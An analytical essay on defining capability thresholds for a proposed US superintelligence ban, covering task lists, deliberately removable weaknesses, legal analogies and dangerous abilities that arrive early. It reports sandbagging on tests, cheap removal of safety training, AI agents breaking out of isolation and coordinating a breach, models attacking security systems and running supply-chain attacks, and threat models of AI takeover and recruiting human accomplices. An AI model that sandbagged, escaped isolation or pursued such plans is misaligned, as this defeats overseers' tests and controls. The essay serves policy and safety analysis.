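Other tasks are valuable partly because a person does them. A Catholic who goes to confession needs a priest, even if a computer could give wise advice. A witness's testimony matters because that witness saw what happened. A Go program such as KataGo can't win a human championship, however well it plays. A bereaved person may value a friend's visit more than anything the friend says.

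Some tasks are valued because a person, and sometimes a particular person, did them. An AI can tie with people at a task where people already reach the ceiling, but it usually can't compete at all when the value depends on who did the work.

Some of these barriers would also stop most humans. A stranger can't testify about what the witness saw or replace an old friend, though the stranger may be just as intelligent. The jury rule is different because legislators could change it. An AI could then become eligible without any improvement in its abilities.

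### How surveys of AI researchers handled these tasks

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run a survey since 2016 and announced the latest edition in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In one question, respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition, defines this as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

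The questionnaire, as reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also told respondents, "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and gave the example of being accepted as a jury member. Respondents were therefore supposed to set aside whether a court would accept a machine as a juror but still consider whether the machine could weigh the evidence. The next sentence is "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a task still counts if a machine could do it but people choose not to use one.

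AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the editions of the survey as very similar, so the latest one probably used the same exclusion. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports that researchers in the latest edition gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. AI Impacts also collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026.

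The exclusion does not cover human-ceiling tasks such as noughts and crosses, because being human is no advantage in them. A machine can play noughts and crosses more cheaply than a person but not better, so under a literal reading high-level machine intelligence would never arrive. Respondents who gave dates presumably ignored such cases. Forecasters presumably did the same in a separate survey, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, in which the median forecaster expected AI to be better than humans at "every cognitive task" by 2030. People readily make such allowances in a forecast, but a court might not when a developer's freedom is at stake.

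The AI Impacts survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the similar gap in the previous edition by the need for companies to adopt the machines. That may not be the reason, because Portfolio describes the question as asking when every occupation could be automated, which concerns capability rather than adoption. According to the survey paper, the reason is unclear, although differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Thinking about occupations might remind respondents of priests and judges in a way that thinking about "every task" does not, but the published dates can't show whether this happened.

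### Excluding tasks, counting ties or judging the output

Drafters could exclude both kinds of task, count a tie with humans as outperforming them, or judge only a task's output, regardless of whether a human produced it.

Suppose 12 of the 200 tasks in the earlier example have a human ceiling and eight matter partly because a person does them. System A beats people at the other 180, ties them at the 12 ceiling tasks, and produces better output than they do at the remaining eight. System B performs the same except that it fails at five of the ceiling tasks, much like the models that struggled to tell whether two lines crossed.

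| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Exclude both kinds of task | 180 of 180 (100%) | 180 of 180 (100%) |
| Count ties as wins | 192 of 200 (96%) | 187 of 200 (93.5%) |
| Judge the eight tasks by output alone | 188 of 200 (94%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Count ties and judge by output | 200 of 200 (100%) | 195 of 200 (97.5%) |

Excluding the human-ceiling tasks gives System B a perfect score, although it fails at things a child can do. Many of these tasks are easy for most people, yet uneven AI systems often fail them, so excluding them would remove some of the best evidence of remaining weaknesses.

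Excluding a whole task because part of it requires a human can also leave out important abilities. Many patients want a human therapist, so drafters might exclude therapy altogether. But a therapist must also notice signs of suicide risk, work out what a patient is avoiding and persuade people to change their habits. An AI better than anyone at these things could be very good at manipulating people, which would matter greatly for a ban meant to preserve human control. Excluding live music would similarly leave out a pianist's ability to improvise with other players.

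Counting ties as wins works better for noughts and crosses, because the system still has to play perfectly. Researchers have used this standard in surveys. The first AI Impacts survey asked when AI would "achieve or surpass" professional performance at particular tasks, although its definition of high-level machine intelligence required machines to be better. An older questionnaire by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined human-level machines as those that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". It also asked about machines that surpass any human in most professions.

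Müller and Bostrom's two questions illustrate the risk of counting ties on every task. A system that only matched the best people at all 200 tasks would count as superintelligent, although it would be closer to most definitions of AGI. Legislators could avoid this by counting ties only on human-ceiling tasks. They would then need to list those tasks, but for many tasks, such as writing a short poem, nobody can say what the best possible result is.

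Counting ties between AI and humans doesn't settle the case of live music. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a 2023 survey, forecast at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could create a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. That would be a tie between recordings, but a concert audience can see whether musicians are on stage, and many people would not consider a loudspeaker playing the same notes an equal performance. The drafters would have to decide that only the sound matters before they could count a tie.

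Judging only the output would make that decision for them. This approach works well for a jury, because researchers could give an AI the trial evidence and compare its reasoning with that of human jurors, without asking whether a court would accept its verdict. It works less well for live music, because musicians respond to the audience and some of the audience's enjoyment comes from watching people take risks. A recording captures nearly all of the output if that means the sound, but if it means the audience's experience, the output includes knowing that people are playing.

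Therapy is harder still, because the patient's beliefs may affect the result. In a hypothetical trial, an AI conducts therapy by text with two groups of 100 similar patients. One group believes the therapist is human, and 60 patients recover. The other knows it is a computer, and 45 recover because some patients reveal less or stop attending. In a third group, treated by a human therapist, 55 recover. The AI outperforms the human therapist only when patients don't know it is an AI.

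Neither result clearly measures the AI's output. Hiding that the therapist is an AI removes the effect of patients' prejudice, but being willing to confide in a person may be part of how therapy works. Such a trial would also partly test whether the AI could deceive patients, and an ethics committee would probably not allow it. Expert judges could compare transcripts, but a transcript they admire may not come from therapy that helps the patient recover.

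### Enlarging the excluded class

If developers could defend themselves under a ban by arguing that a task is valued because humans do it, they would have a reason to make that argument about ordinary work. Clients may prefer a human lawyer, parents may prefer a human teacher, and a company's board may want a person to explain the accounts. A developer could cite surveys showing these preferences to support the argument.

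The effect depends on what happens to a task after the developer wins the argument. In year 5 of the example, the system outperforms people at 184 of 200 tasks, or 92%. If tasks that depend on a person stay on the list and count as failures for AI, reclassifying five of the 184 would bring the system below a 90% threshold:

(184 − 5) / 200 = 89.5%

If those tasks leave the list instead, both the number of wins and the total fall, so the developer has to remove 41:

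(184 − 41) / (200 − 41) = 89.9%

Exclusion is therefore much harder to exploit at that threshold. Under a literal "all" rule, the developer would gain nothing by removing tasks the system wins, because the 16 failures would remain. Prosecutors could also exploit an exclusion by removing failures. If the failures included negotiation, for example, prosecutors could argue that people have an intrinsic advantage in it because others trust them. Removing all 16 failures would raise the system's score to 100%.

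Developers could also influence people's preferences. A company could give its system an irritating manner or put a prominent warning on everything it writes, then use customers' complaints as evidence that people prefer humans to do the work. Laws that reserve work for licensed professionals could have a similar effect even if no one acted in bad faith. If a legislature required a human signature on every tax return, a developer might argue that preparing the return was a human task, although the AI could do all the calculations.

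AI Impacts' instruction to consider feasibility instead of adoption rules out most of these arguments. A client's refusal to hire an AI lawyer doesn't show that AI can't do the work. The instruction is less helpful for therapy, where a patient's reluctance to confide in a computer could be either a failure to adopt the technology or a reason it doesn't work. Legislators would be safest writing a short, closed list of exclusions before any test. It could cover formal roles such as juror, witness and championship competitor, while the abilities needed for those roles would stay on the task list.

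### Whether being human is part of a cognitive task

One could argue that who performs a cognitive task is not part of the task, because being human is not an ability. A collector may pay far more for a Rembrandt than for an identical-looking copy, but the price difference doesn't show that the copyist paints less well. Likewise, KataGo's exclusion from human championships is not evidence of how well it plays Go. On this view, legislators don't need an exclusion for confession or testimony, because the word "cognitive" already limits the comparison to listening, remembering and reasoning.

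This is convincing for formal roles but less so for social tasks. Whether someone is comforted or persuaded depends partly on who they think is speaking. A doctor's reassurance may calm a patient when the same words from a stranger would not, yet most people would still consider reassurance a skill. Excluding everything that depends on identity would therefore exclude part of some cognitive tasks, though a fair test could give the AI and the person the same introduction.

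Others may regard people's preference for humans as a real and lasting limit on what AI can do. Chess is some evidence for this, since people still follow human championships decades after computers surpassed the best players. Concerts also survived the invention of recorded music. But spectators want to see a contest or a performance, while most people who hire an accountant want a correct tax return. Some people may also prefer a machine, for example when describing an embarrassing medical problem.

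A ban intended to protect jobs could reasonably take into account people's lasting preference for human work, because a pianist who still draws an audience still has an income, even if a machine plays better. That preference would do much less to keep AI under human control, because a system can send messages without revealing that it is a machine, and the recipients' preference for people would then help it.

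## Weaknesses left in on purpose or cheap to remove

No system can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, but developers choose many of a system's other weaknesses when they decide what data to train it on, which tools to connect it to and which skills to spend money on. If a ban covers only systems that outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, a developer can stay within the law by leaving out a few abilities, which a customer or a thief may later be able to add in a week.

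With the list of 200 tasks, a developer trying to stay under a 95% threshold would presumably give up the few abilities that customers would miss least. A threshold of "most" is much harder to evade, because the developer would have to give up about half the abilities on the list, and few customers would pay for what was left.

### Four gaps with the same score

Suppose four companies each sell a model that fails a virology test. The first removed virology papers from the training data so that its model could not help anyone make a pathogen. The second sells software to accountants and saw no reason to train its model on biology. The third left virology out because its lawyers wanted the model to fail one more task on the official list. The fourth company's model is good at virology and does badly only on the test.

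A threshold that counts passes and failures treats these models alike. If the company with the safety policy and the company with the cautious lawyers removed the same papers, as they may have, their models are equally safe. The danger depends on how easily someone could restore the missing ability, though motive matters for deciding whom to punish. The accountants' software is the most likely to change without anyone trying to evade the law, because the company might decide next year to sell to hospitals.

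The last model has no real weakness. Researchers call this kind of underperformance sandbagging, and van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Sandbagging* that language models could score below their ability on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general test scores. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Regulators would need other evidence, such as the company's internal records, how the system performs for customers, and whether a little further training raises the score far more than expected.

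Intent does matter under the American bill, whose criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A company that left out an ability, knowing any customer could restore it for a few hundred dollars, would find it hard to claim it had not seen the risk.

### Estimating the removal cost

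The removal cost of a weakness is the money, time and skill needed to turn it into a strength. One way to compare weaknesses across systems is to express the money as a share of what the system originally cost to train:

removal cost (%) = 100 × (extra data + computing + staff + tools) / original training cost

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular kind of task, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023), a review of improvements that developers make after the main training. To compare techniques, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most techniques, it was more than five times the amount actually used, and for some more than 20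 times. These figures come from published results rather than new experiments, and a technique that helps with one kind of task may do nothing for another.

Adding a tool can take even less work. A language model that multiplies badly becomes nearly perfect with a calculator, and connecting one takes only an engineer's time. Similarly, the robot arms stood up all ten sets of bottles once they had better controls, with no change to the model.

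A developer can also remove a weakness by connecting the system to another one. A model that plays chess badly can pass each position to a free chess program and report its move. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human notes that neural networks can also "merge" what they have learned, which transfers whole sets of skills between them. If the second system already exists, removing the weakness takes only the resources needed to connect it. If someone has to build it first, the resources used to train it count too.

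Running costs also count. Some techniques have the model produce a hundred answers and pick the best, which costs little to set up but makes each question about a hundred times as expensive to answer.

### Removal cost on the 200-task list

In year 5 the system outperforms people at 184 tasks and fails at 16. Suppose it cost $500 million to train and engineers estimate the following costs for fixing the failures.

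| Cheapest way to remove the weakness | Number of tasks | Cost per task | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool | 4 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning | 6 | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Joining a second system | 3 | $2 million | 0.4% |
| A new training run | 2 | $150 million | 30% |
| No known method | 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The system needs 190 wins to meet a 95% threshold, so it is six short. The number that matters is the cost of the cheapest six repairs. If W is the number of tasks the system already wins, k the number it needs, and c₁, c₂ and so on the removal costs from cheapest to dearest, the cost of crossing the threshold is:

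C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m, where m = k − W

In this example, reaching the threshold takes four tools and two rounds of fine-tuning, costing $1.2 million, or 0.24% of the training cost. A ban that also covered any system able to reach the threshold for 1% of its training cost or less would apply in year 5, two years before the 95% rule alone. If the threshold were all tasks, this addition would make no difference, because no amount of money would remove the last weakness.

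These costs are invented, and the sum assumes that the repairs don't interfere with each other. Fine-tuning a model on one skill can make it worse at others, so six repairs together might cost more than six separate ones.

Using a share of the training cost also has a drawback. One per cent is $5 million for a model that cost $500 million, but $50 million for one that cost $5 billion, and few people could spend that much. A regulator can use the percentage to judge how close the developer is to a banned system. If the worry is that criminals will steal the model, or that its developer will publish it for anyone to download, the dollar amount is more useful.

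Removing a deliberate restriction from a published model can cost very little. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen et al., 2023) reports spending less than $200 to undo the training that made Meta's models refuse harmful requests. Meta reported using about 1.7 million chip-hours to train the largest of these models. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that training cost about $2.6 million, so undoing the refusals cost less than 0.01% as much.

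That experiment removed a refusal from models that already had the knowledge. Knowledge that a model never had is harder to add by fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to exclude text relevant to biological weapons. The gap survived fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than safeguards added after training had withstood. But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An estimate based on fine-tuning alone would therefore have greatly overstated how hard the weakness was to remove, because that depends on the easiest method.

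### The "easily be modified" clause

The first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, from 3 September, tried to deal with this problem by including systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the capabilities it described. It did not specify who would do the modifying or whether connecting a second system would count.

The phrase probably did not make it into the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill as covering a system that beats human performance in "most domains or tasks" and does not mention modification. The sponsors' release of 23 September, as quoted by Common Dreams, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* don't mention it either. All three condense the bill and could have dropped a qualifier, but it would be odd for all of them to omit a clause that widened the ban this much.

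Losing the clause would also affect another part of the sponsors' plan. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar said the new agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as unauthorised cyberattacks. With the clause, a system would still be covered if its developer had removed a capability that anyone could easily restore. Without it, the test would not distinguish a system whose capability had been superficially removed from one that had really lost it.

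The bill's separate ban on systems with "precursor characteristics" also depends on what a system could become, but more loosely. According to Reason, the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, any one of which is enough. That wording sets no limit on the time or money required, so it could include a trait that leads to superintelligence only after ten years of work and a hundred billion dollars.

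The obvious objection to any such clause is that it would cover nearly every strong model. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading models, because its sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the precursor list. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. Both could be right, since a small customer-service chatbot may have none of the listed traits.

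The same objection applies to "easily be modified", but its strength depends on what the system could easily become. The threshold in the 3 September summary was already low enough that it arguably covered products now on sale, and the clause would have extended it to models that needed some fine-tuning and a few tools to reach it. With the threshold in the Statement on Superintelligence, a few million dollars of fine-tuning would not bring today's models near it, and the clause would cover only systems that were already nearly superintelligent, which are the ones a ban is meant to stop.

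Even with a high threshold, what counts as an easy fix changes over time, so a model that was legal in March could become illegal in June because a university published a better way to fine-tune it. If the developer has already released the model for download, nobody can recall the copies. A law could judge each model by the methods known on its release date and add a safety margin, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

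It is also hard to measure how much effort it would take to remove a weakness without removing it. To prove that six easy repairs would take a system past the threshold, an inspector would have to make them, and so build the banned system. Inspectors could reduce this risk by making each repair on a separate copy, or on a smaller model of the same design, and adding up the effort. That would miss any interaction between the repairs, which may be the most dangerous part.

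### Guns, missiles and car exhausts

Legislators have faced the same problem with objects that are harmless until someone alters them. American federal law defines a machine gun to include a weapon that "can be readily restored" to fire automatically. In United States v. Smith, in 1973, an appeals court held that a gun met this definition although restoring it would take eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. In a later case over an M14 rifle, another appeals court listed factors to consider, including the time, skill, equipment and expense needed and whether the parts were easy to get. Together, these factors closely resemble removal cost, measured in effort instead of as a share of the original price.

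Bondi v. VanDerStok (2025) concerned kits of parts for building guns at home. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, and in 2022 the government issued a rule that applied this to some kits. One person who had never seen a particular kit turned it into a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the whole rule by seven votes to two, holding that the Act covers at least some kits. It left harder cases for later, so nobody yet knows how many hours of work would be too many. "Restored" suggests that the weapon could once fire automatically, while "converted" does not. By analogy, removing an AI system's safety refusals would restore a capability, while teaching it a skill missing from its training data would convert it.

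Export controls on missiles are based on maximum capability. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries, is strictest about rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Its members calculate range from the design, with full fuel tanks, and ignore operating restrictions. They account for trade-offs between payload and range, so a rocket that carries 700 kilograms for 250 kilometres may still be covered if it could fly further with a lighter load. India and Russia gave the BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometres, just under the limit, and India tested a longer-range version within a year of joining the regime in 2016.

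Car emissions law compares performance in a test with performance in use. American regulations ban "defeat devices", which make pollution controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that ran the controls fully only in official tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The violation was the difference between the two results, and no one had to prove the best the engine could do.

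Suppose the year 5 system is six tasks short of the threshold. It never had the missing skills, but a capable team could add them in a month for $1.2 million.

| Legal model | What it measures | Result for the year 5 system |
|---|---|---|
| "Readily restored" | Effort to return a weapon to an earlier ability | Probably not covered, because the skills were never there |
| "Readily be converted" | Effort to make a weapon work for the first time | Covered if a month's work counts as ready |
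| Missile limits | Best performance the design allows | Depends on whether added tools are part of the design |
| Defeat devices | Gap between test results and normal use | Not covered, because the system fails in both |

A conversion rule best fits weaknesses that are easy to remove, and a defeat-device rule best fits underperformance in tests. A ban might need both. The missile rule is useful only because it disregards operating restrictions, which matters for AI because a company can lift its own terms of use in an afternoon.

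### Aguirre's three properties

Developers can also leave abilities out on purpose to make AI safer. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes full AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many fields and adapting to new ones) and high intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). It proposes that developers build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable but doesn't have all three at once. A protein-folding program, for example, is highly intelligent in one field but has almost no generality. Developers of systems that combine the three would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while developers of more limited systems would have some legal protection from this liability.

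This avoids counting tasks but raises the same question about gaps, because the missing property protects people only if it is hard to add. Autonomy looks the easiest to add. Much of it comes from the software around a model, which lets the model use tools, check results and continue without asking anyone. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind other abilities but that the major companies were putting vast resources into it. AI agents now complete software tasks that take people many hours.

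Generality is hard to build into a narrow program, but a developer may not need to do so. A general language model can call the protein-folding program whenever it needs a structure, and the pair then has both generality and intelligence. Intelligence is probably the hardest property to add with little computing power, since a mediocre general model usually needs a much larger training run to become an expert. Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computing power used for training and operation, which would make that step harder still. But Davidson and colleagues found gains equivalent to five or more times the original computing power, so a cap on training alone would leave a lot of room for improvement afterwards.

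A missing ability also protects only against harms that require that ability. A system without autonomy can't pursue a plan of its own, so the limit helps against loss of control. The same limit does much less to stop a person from using the system to design a weapon, because that person can decide each step and prompt the system for it.

Besides the missing property, Aguirre requires developers to make Tool AI controllable to a degree that matches its capability. Whether a model meets that condition depends heavily on who holds it. If a company runs a powerful model on its own servers and never lets it act without approval, the model's lack of autonomy is a real limit as long as the company keeps to that policy and keeps the model secure. Once the company publishes the model, anyone with suitable computers can write software that lets it act alone.

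## Dangerous abilities that arrive before general superiority

An AI system could be dangerous long before anyone removes its last weaknesses. The system in the earlier example can shut down a power grid but still loses to people at harmless puzzles. A ban triggered only by superiority at "essentially all cognitive tasks" would not apply until after such a system existed.

### Why a few abilities might be enough

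The argument starts from the claim that an AI would need only some abilities to break or take over large systems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names six that he considered strategically important: improving one's own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. He called these abilities "superpowers" when a system was good enough at them. He thought a full superintelligence would have all six, but that a system with only some could use them to gain the others. For example, a system that was extremely good at improving itself could make itself a better hacker. The list was a philosopher's judgment in 2014, when no AI had any of these superpowers.

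The earlier formulas for crossing times can show when the claim holds. Let Sᵢ be the date when ability i becomes good enough for a harmful plan. Each plan becomes possible when the last ability it needs arrives, and the danger begins with the earliest plan:

date of danger = min over all plans of [ max of Sᵢ over the abilities that plan needs ]

On the list of 200 tasks, suppose that shutting down a power grid needs 12 abilities, all in the nine domains where the system has overtaken people by year 3. The grid is then at risk from year 3, four years before a 95% rule applies. Now suppose the tenth domain is negotiation, and that taking over a government needs a negotiating skill that the system acquires only in year 9. The 95% rule then applies two years before a takeover becomes possible.

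The skill needed for a dangerous act can also differ from the skill needed to outperform people. A competent burglar can get past a poor lock, while overpowering every government at once might take abilities far beyond those of any human.

The argument also depends on dangerous abilities improving faster than the rest. Hacking is a good candidate, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, so developers can train models on it much as they do on mathematics. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve models' coding, which uses many of the same skills as hacking.

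The remaining weaknesses might still protect people if nothing could make up for them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that large numbers could. In his view, AI systems would not even need to be superhuman, because whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies:

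copies = C / (r × T)

Here C is the computation used in training, r is the computation one copy needs per second, and T is the number of seconds in a year. If C is about 10^30 operations and r is about 10^14, roughly the estimates behind Karnofsky's figure, about 320 million copies could work for a year, nearly the population of the United States. Both estimates are very uncertain. But even if C were a hundred times smaller, there would be about three million copies, more than the number of soldiers in the world's largest army. Karnofsky expected such systems to also recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

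Running more copies of an AI can't make up for every gap in its abilities, because the copies all have the same weaknesses. If one copy can't keep track of a plan for a month, a million copies can't either. Copies help most when a plan needs more attempts, more speed or more work done at once.

### Computer security

The clearest evidence comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

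Coey's point about a single weak step applies to such a plan. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% overall success rate would imply a 96.3% chance of success at each step. If the model's chance at one step then fell to 10%, its overall success rate would drop to about 3%.

Mythos Preview got stuck on AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It failed in the ordinary office part, so the test revealed little about its skill with the equipment. In May 2026, a month after the first results, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A weakness that blocks a whole plan may therefore not last long.

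Both simulations were easier than attacking a well-run company. Nobody was defending the networks, setting off alarms had no consequences, and the models started with network access. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

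On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that reached the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs.

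The same family of models does badly at much easier work. GPT-6.2 Astra put no laundry into the washing machine in the robot benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra struggled to build financial models in spreadsheets. Of these two tasks, only the spreadsheet work would matter to a threshold limited to cognitive tasks. The models are therefore good evidence that an ability to attack networks can be far more advanced than other abilities.

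They are weaker evidence about real attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. Zero Energy was small and had no real users or cloud services. It had automatic protection on its computers but still no security staff. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, said the results did not show that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Help Net Security reported that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Many of those networks are probably less secure than the simulated one.

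OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for hazardous abilities. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

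In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said Astra was the first model to reach it. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer.

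Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". So a model can be Critical by OpenAI's definition and still fail at the most difficult attacks.

Real attacks with AI have so far been less novel. In November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though benefit payments continued normally. The prime minister said the attack appeared to have involved AI tools, but investigators had not confirmed this when IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* was published. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked,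 but their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits Karnofsky's point about numbers better than Bostrom's idea of superhuman hacking.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents that it had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

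OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The company paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test scored them. The breach is evidence that many copies can coordinate for days without their developer noticing, though it was far from an attempt to seize power and did no damage on the scale of a power cut.

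GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated attack, yet it took part in a successful attack on a real company in July. The real attack involved hundreds of agents, a second model and a different target. Even so, a developer can't safely assume that a model is harmless because it fails a simulated attack.

OpenAI later tested for similar behaviour by tempting models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through the software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

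### Persuasion and biology

Persuasion would help an AI recruit the people it needed. In a study that AISI researchers published in the journal Science in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

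In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study that had not yet been peer reviewed, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is fairly strong evidence of superhuman ability at one kind of persuasion. But giving to charity costs the donor little and breaks no rules, so the result may be weak evidence that AI could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station.

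An AI looking for accomplices would also risk exposure. If one message in 2,000 found a willing helper and one in 100 led someone to report it, the AI could expect about 20 reports for every helper. Fraudsters can operate with similar ratios because the police don't follow up most reports, but a plan against a government would probably attract more attention. An AI could avoid some of this risk by hiring people for harmless-looking errands without telling them the purpose.

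Biology provides the best evidence that a missing skill can block a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran with 153 novices between June and August 2025. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved.

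The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI might have almost doubled the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but none of those differences was significant.

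The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have come out. Newer models might give better advice, but novices would still have to do the physical work themselves. The trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help experienced biologists, who already have hands-on skills.

No published result shows one model with all of Bostrom's superpowers. The hacking results come from the Astra models, and the persuasion results come from earlier models. A plan that needed both abilities might still fail, for example if the model that was best at hacking could not keep its human helpers loyal for long enough.

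### Named clusters of abilities

Companies' safety frameworks already set thresholds for individual hazardous abilities, regardless of a model's other weaknesses. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or complete the whole process itself through connected equipment. Anthropic also distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. A model meets one of Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds if it makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper.

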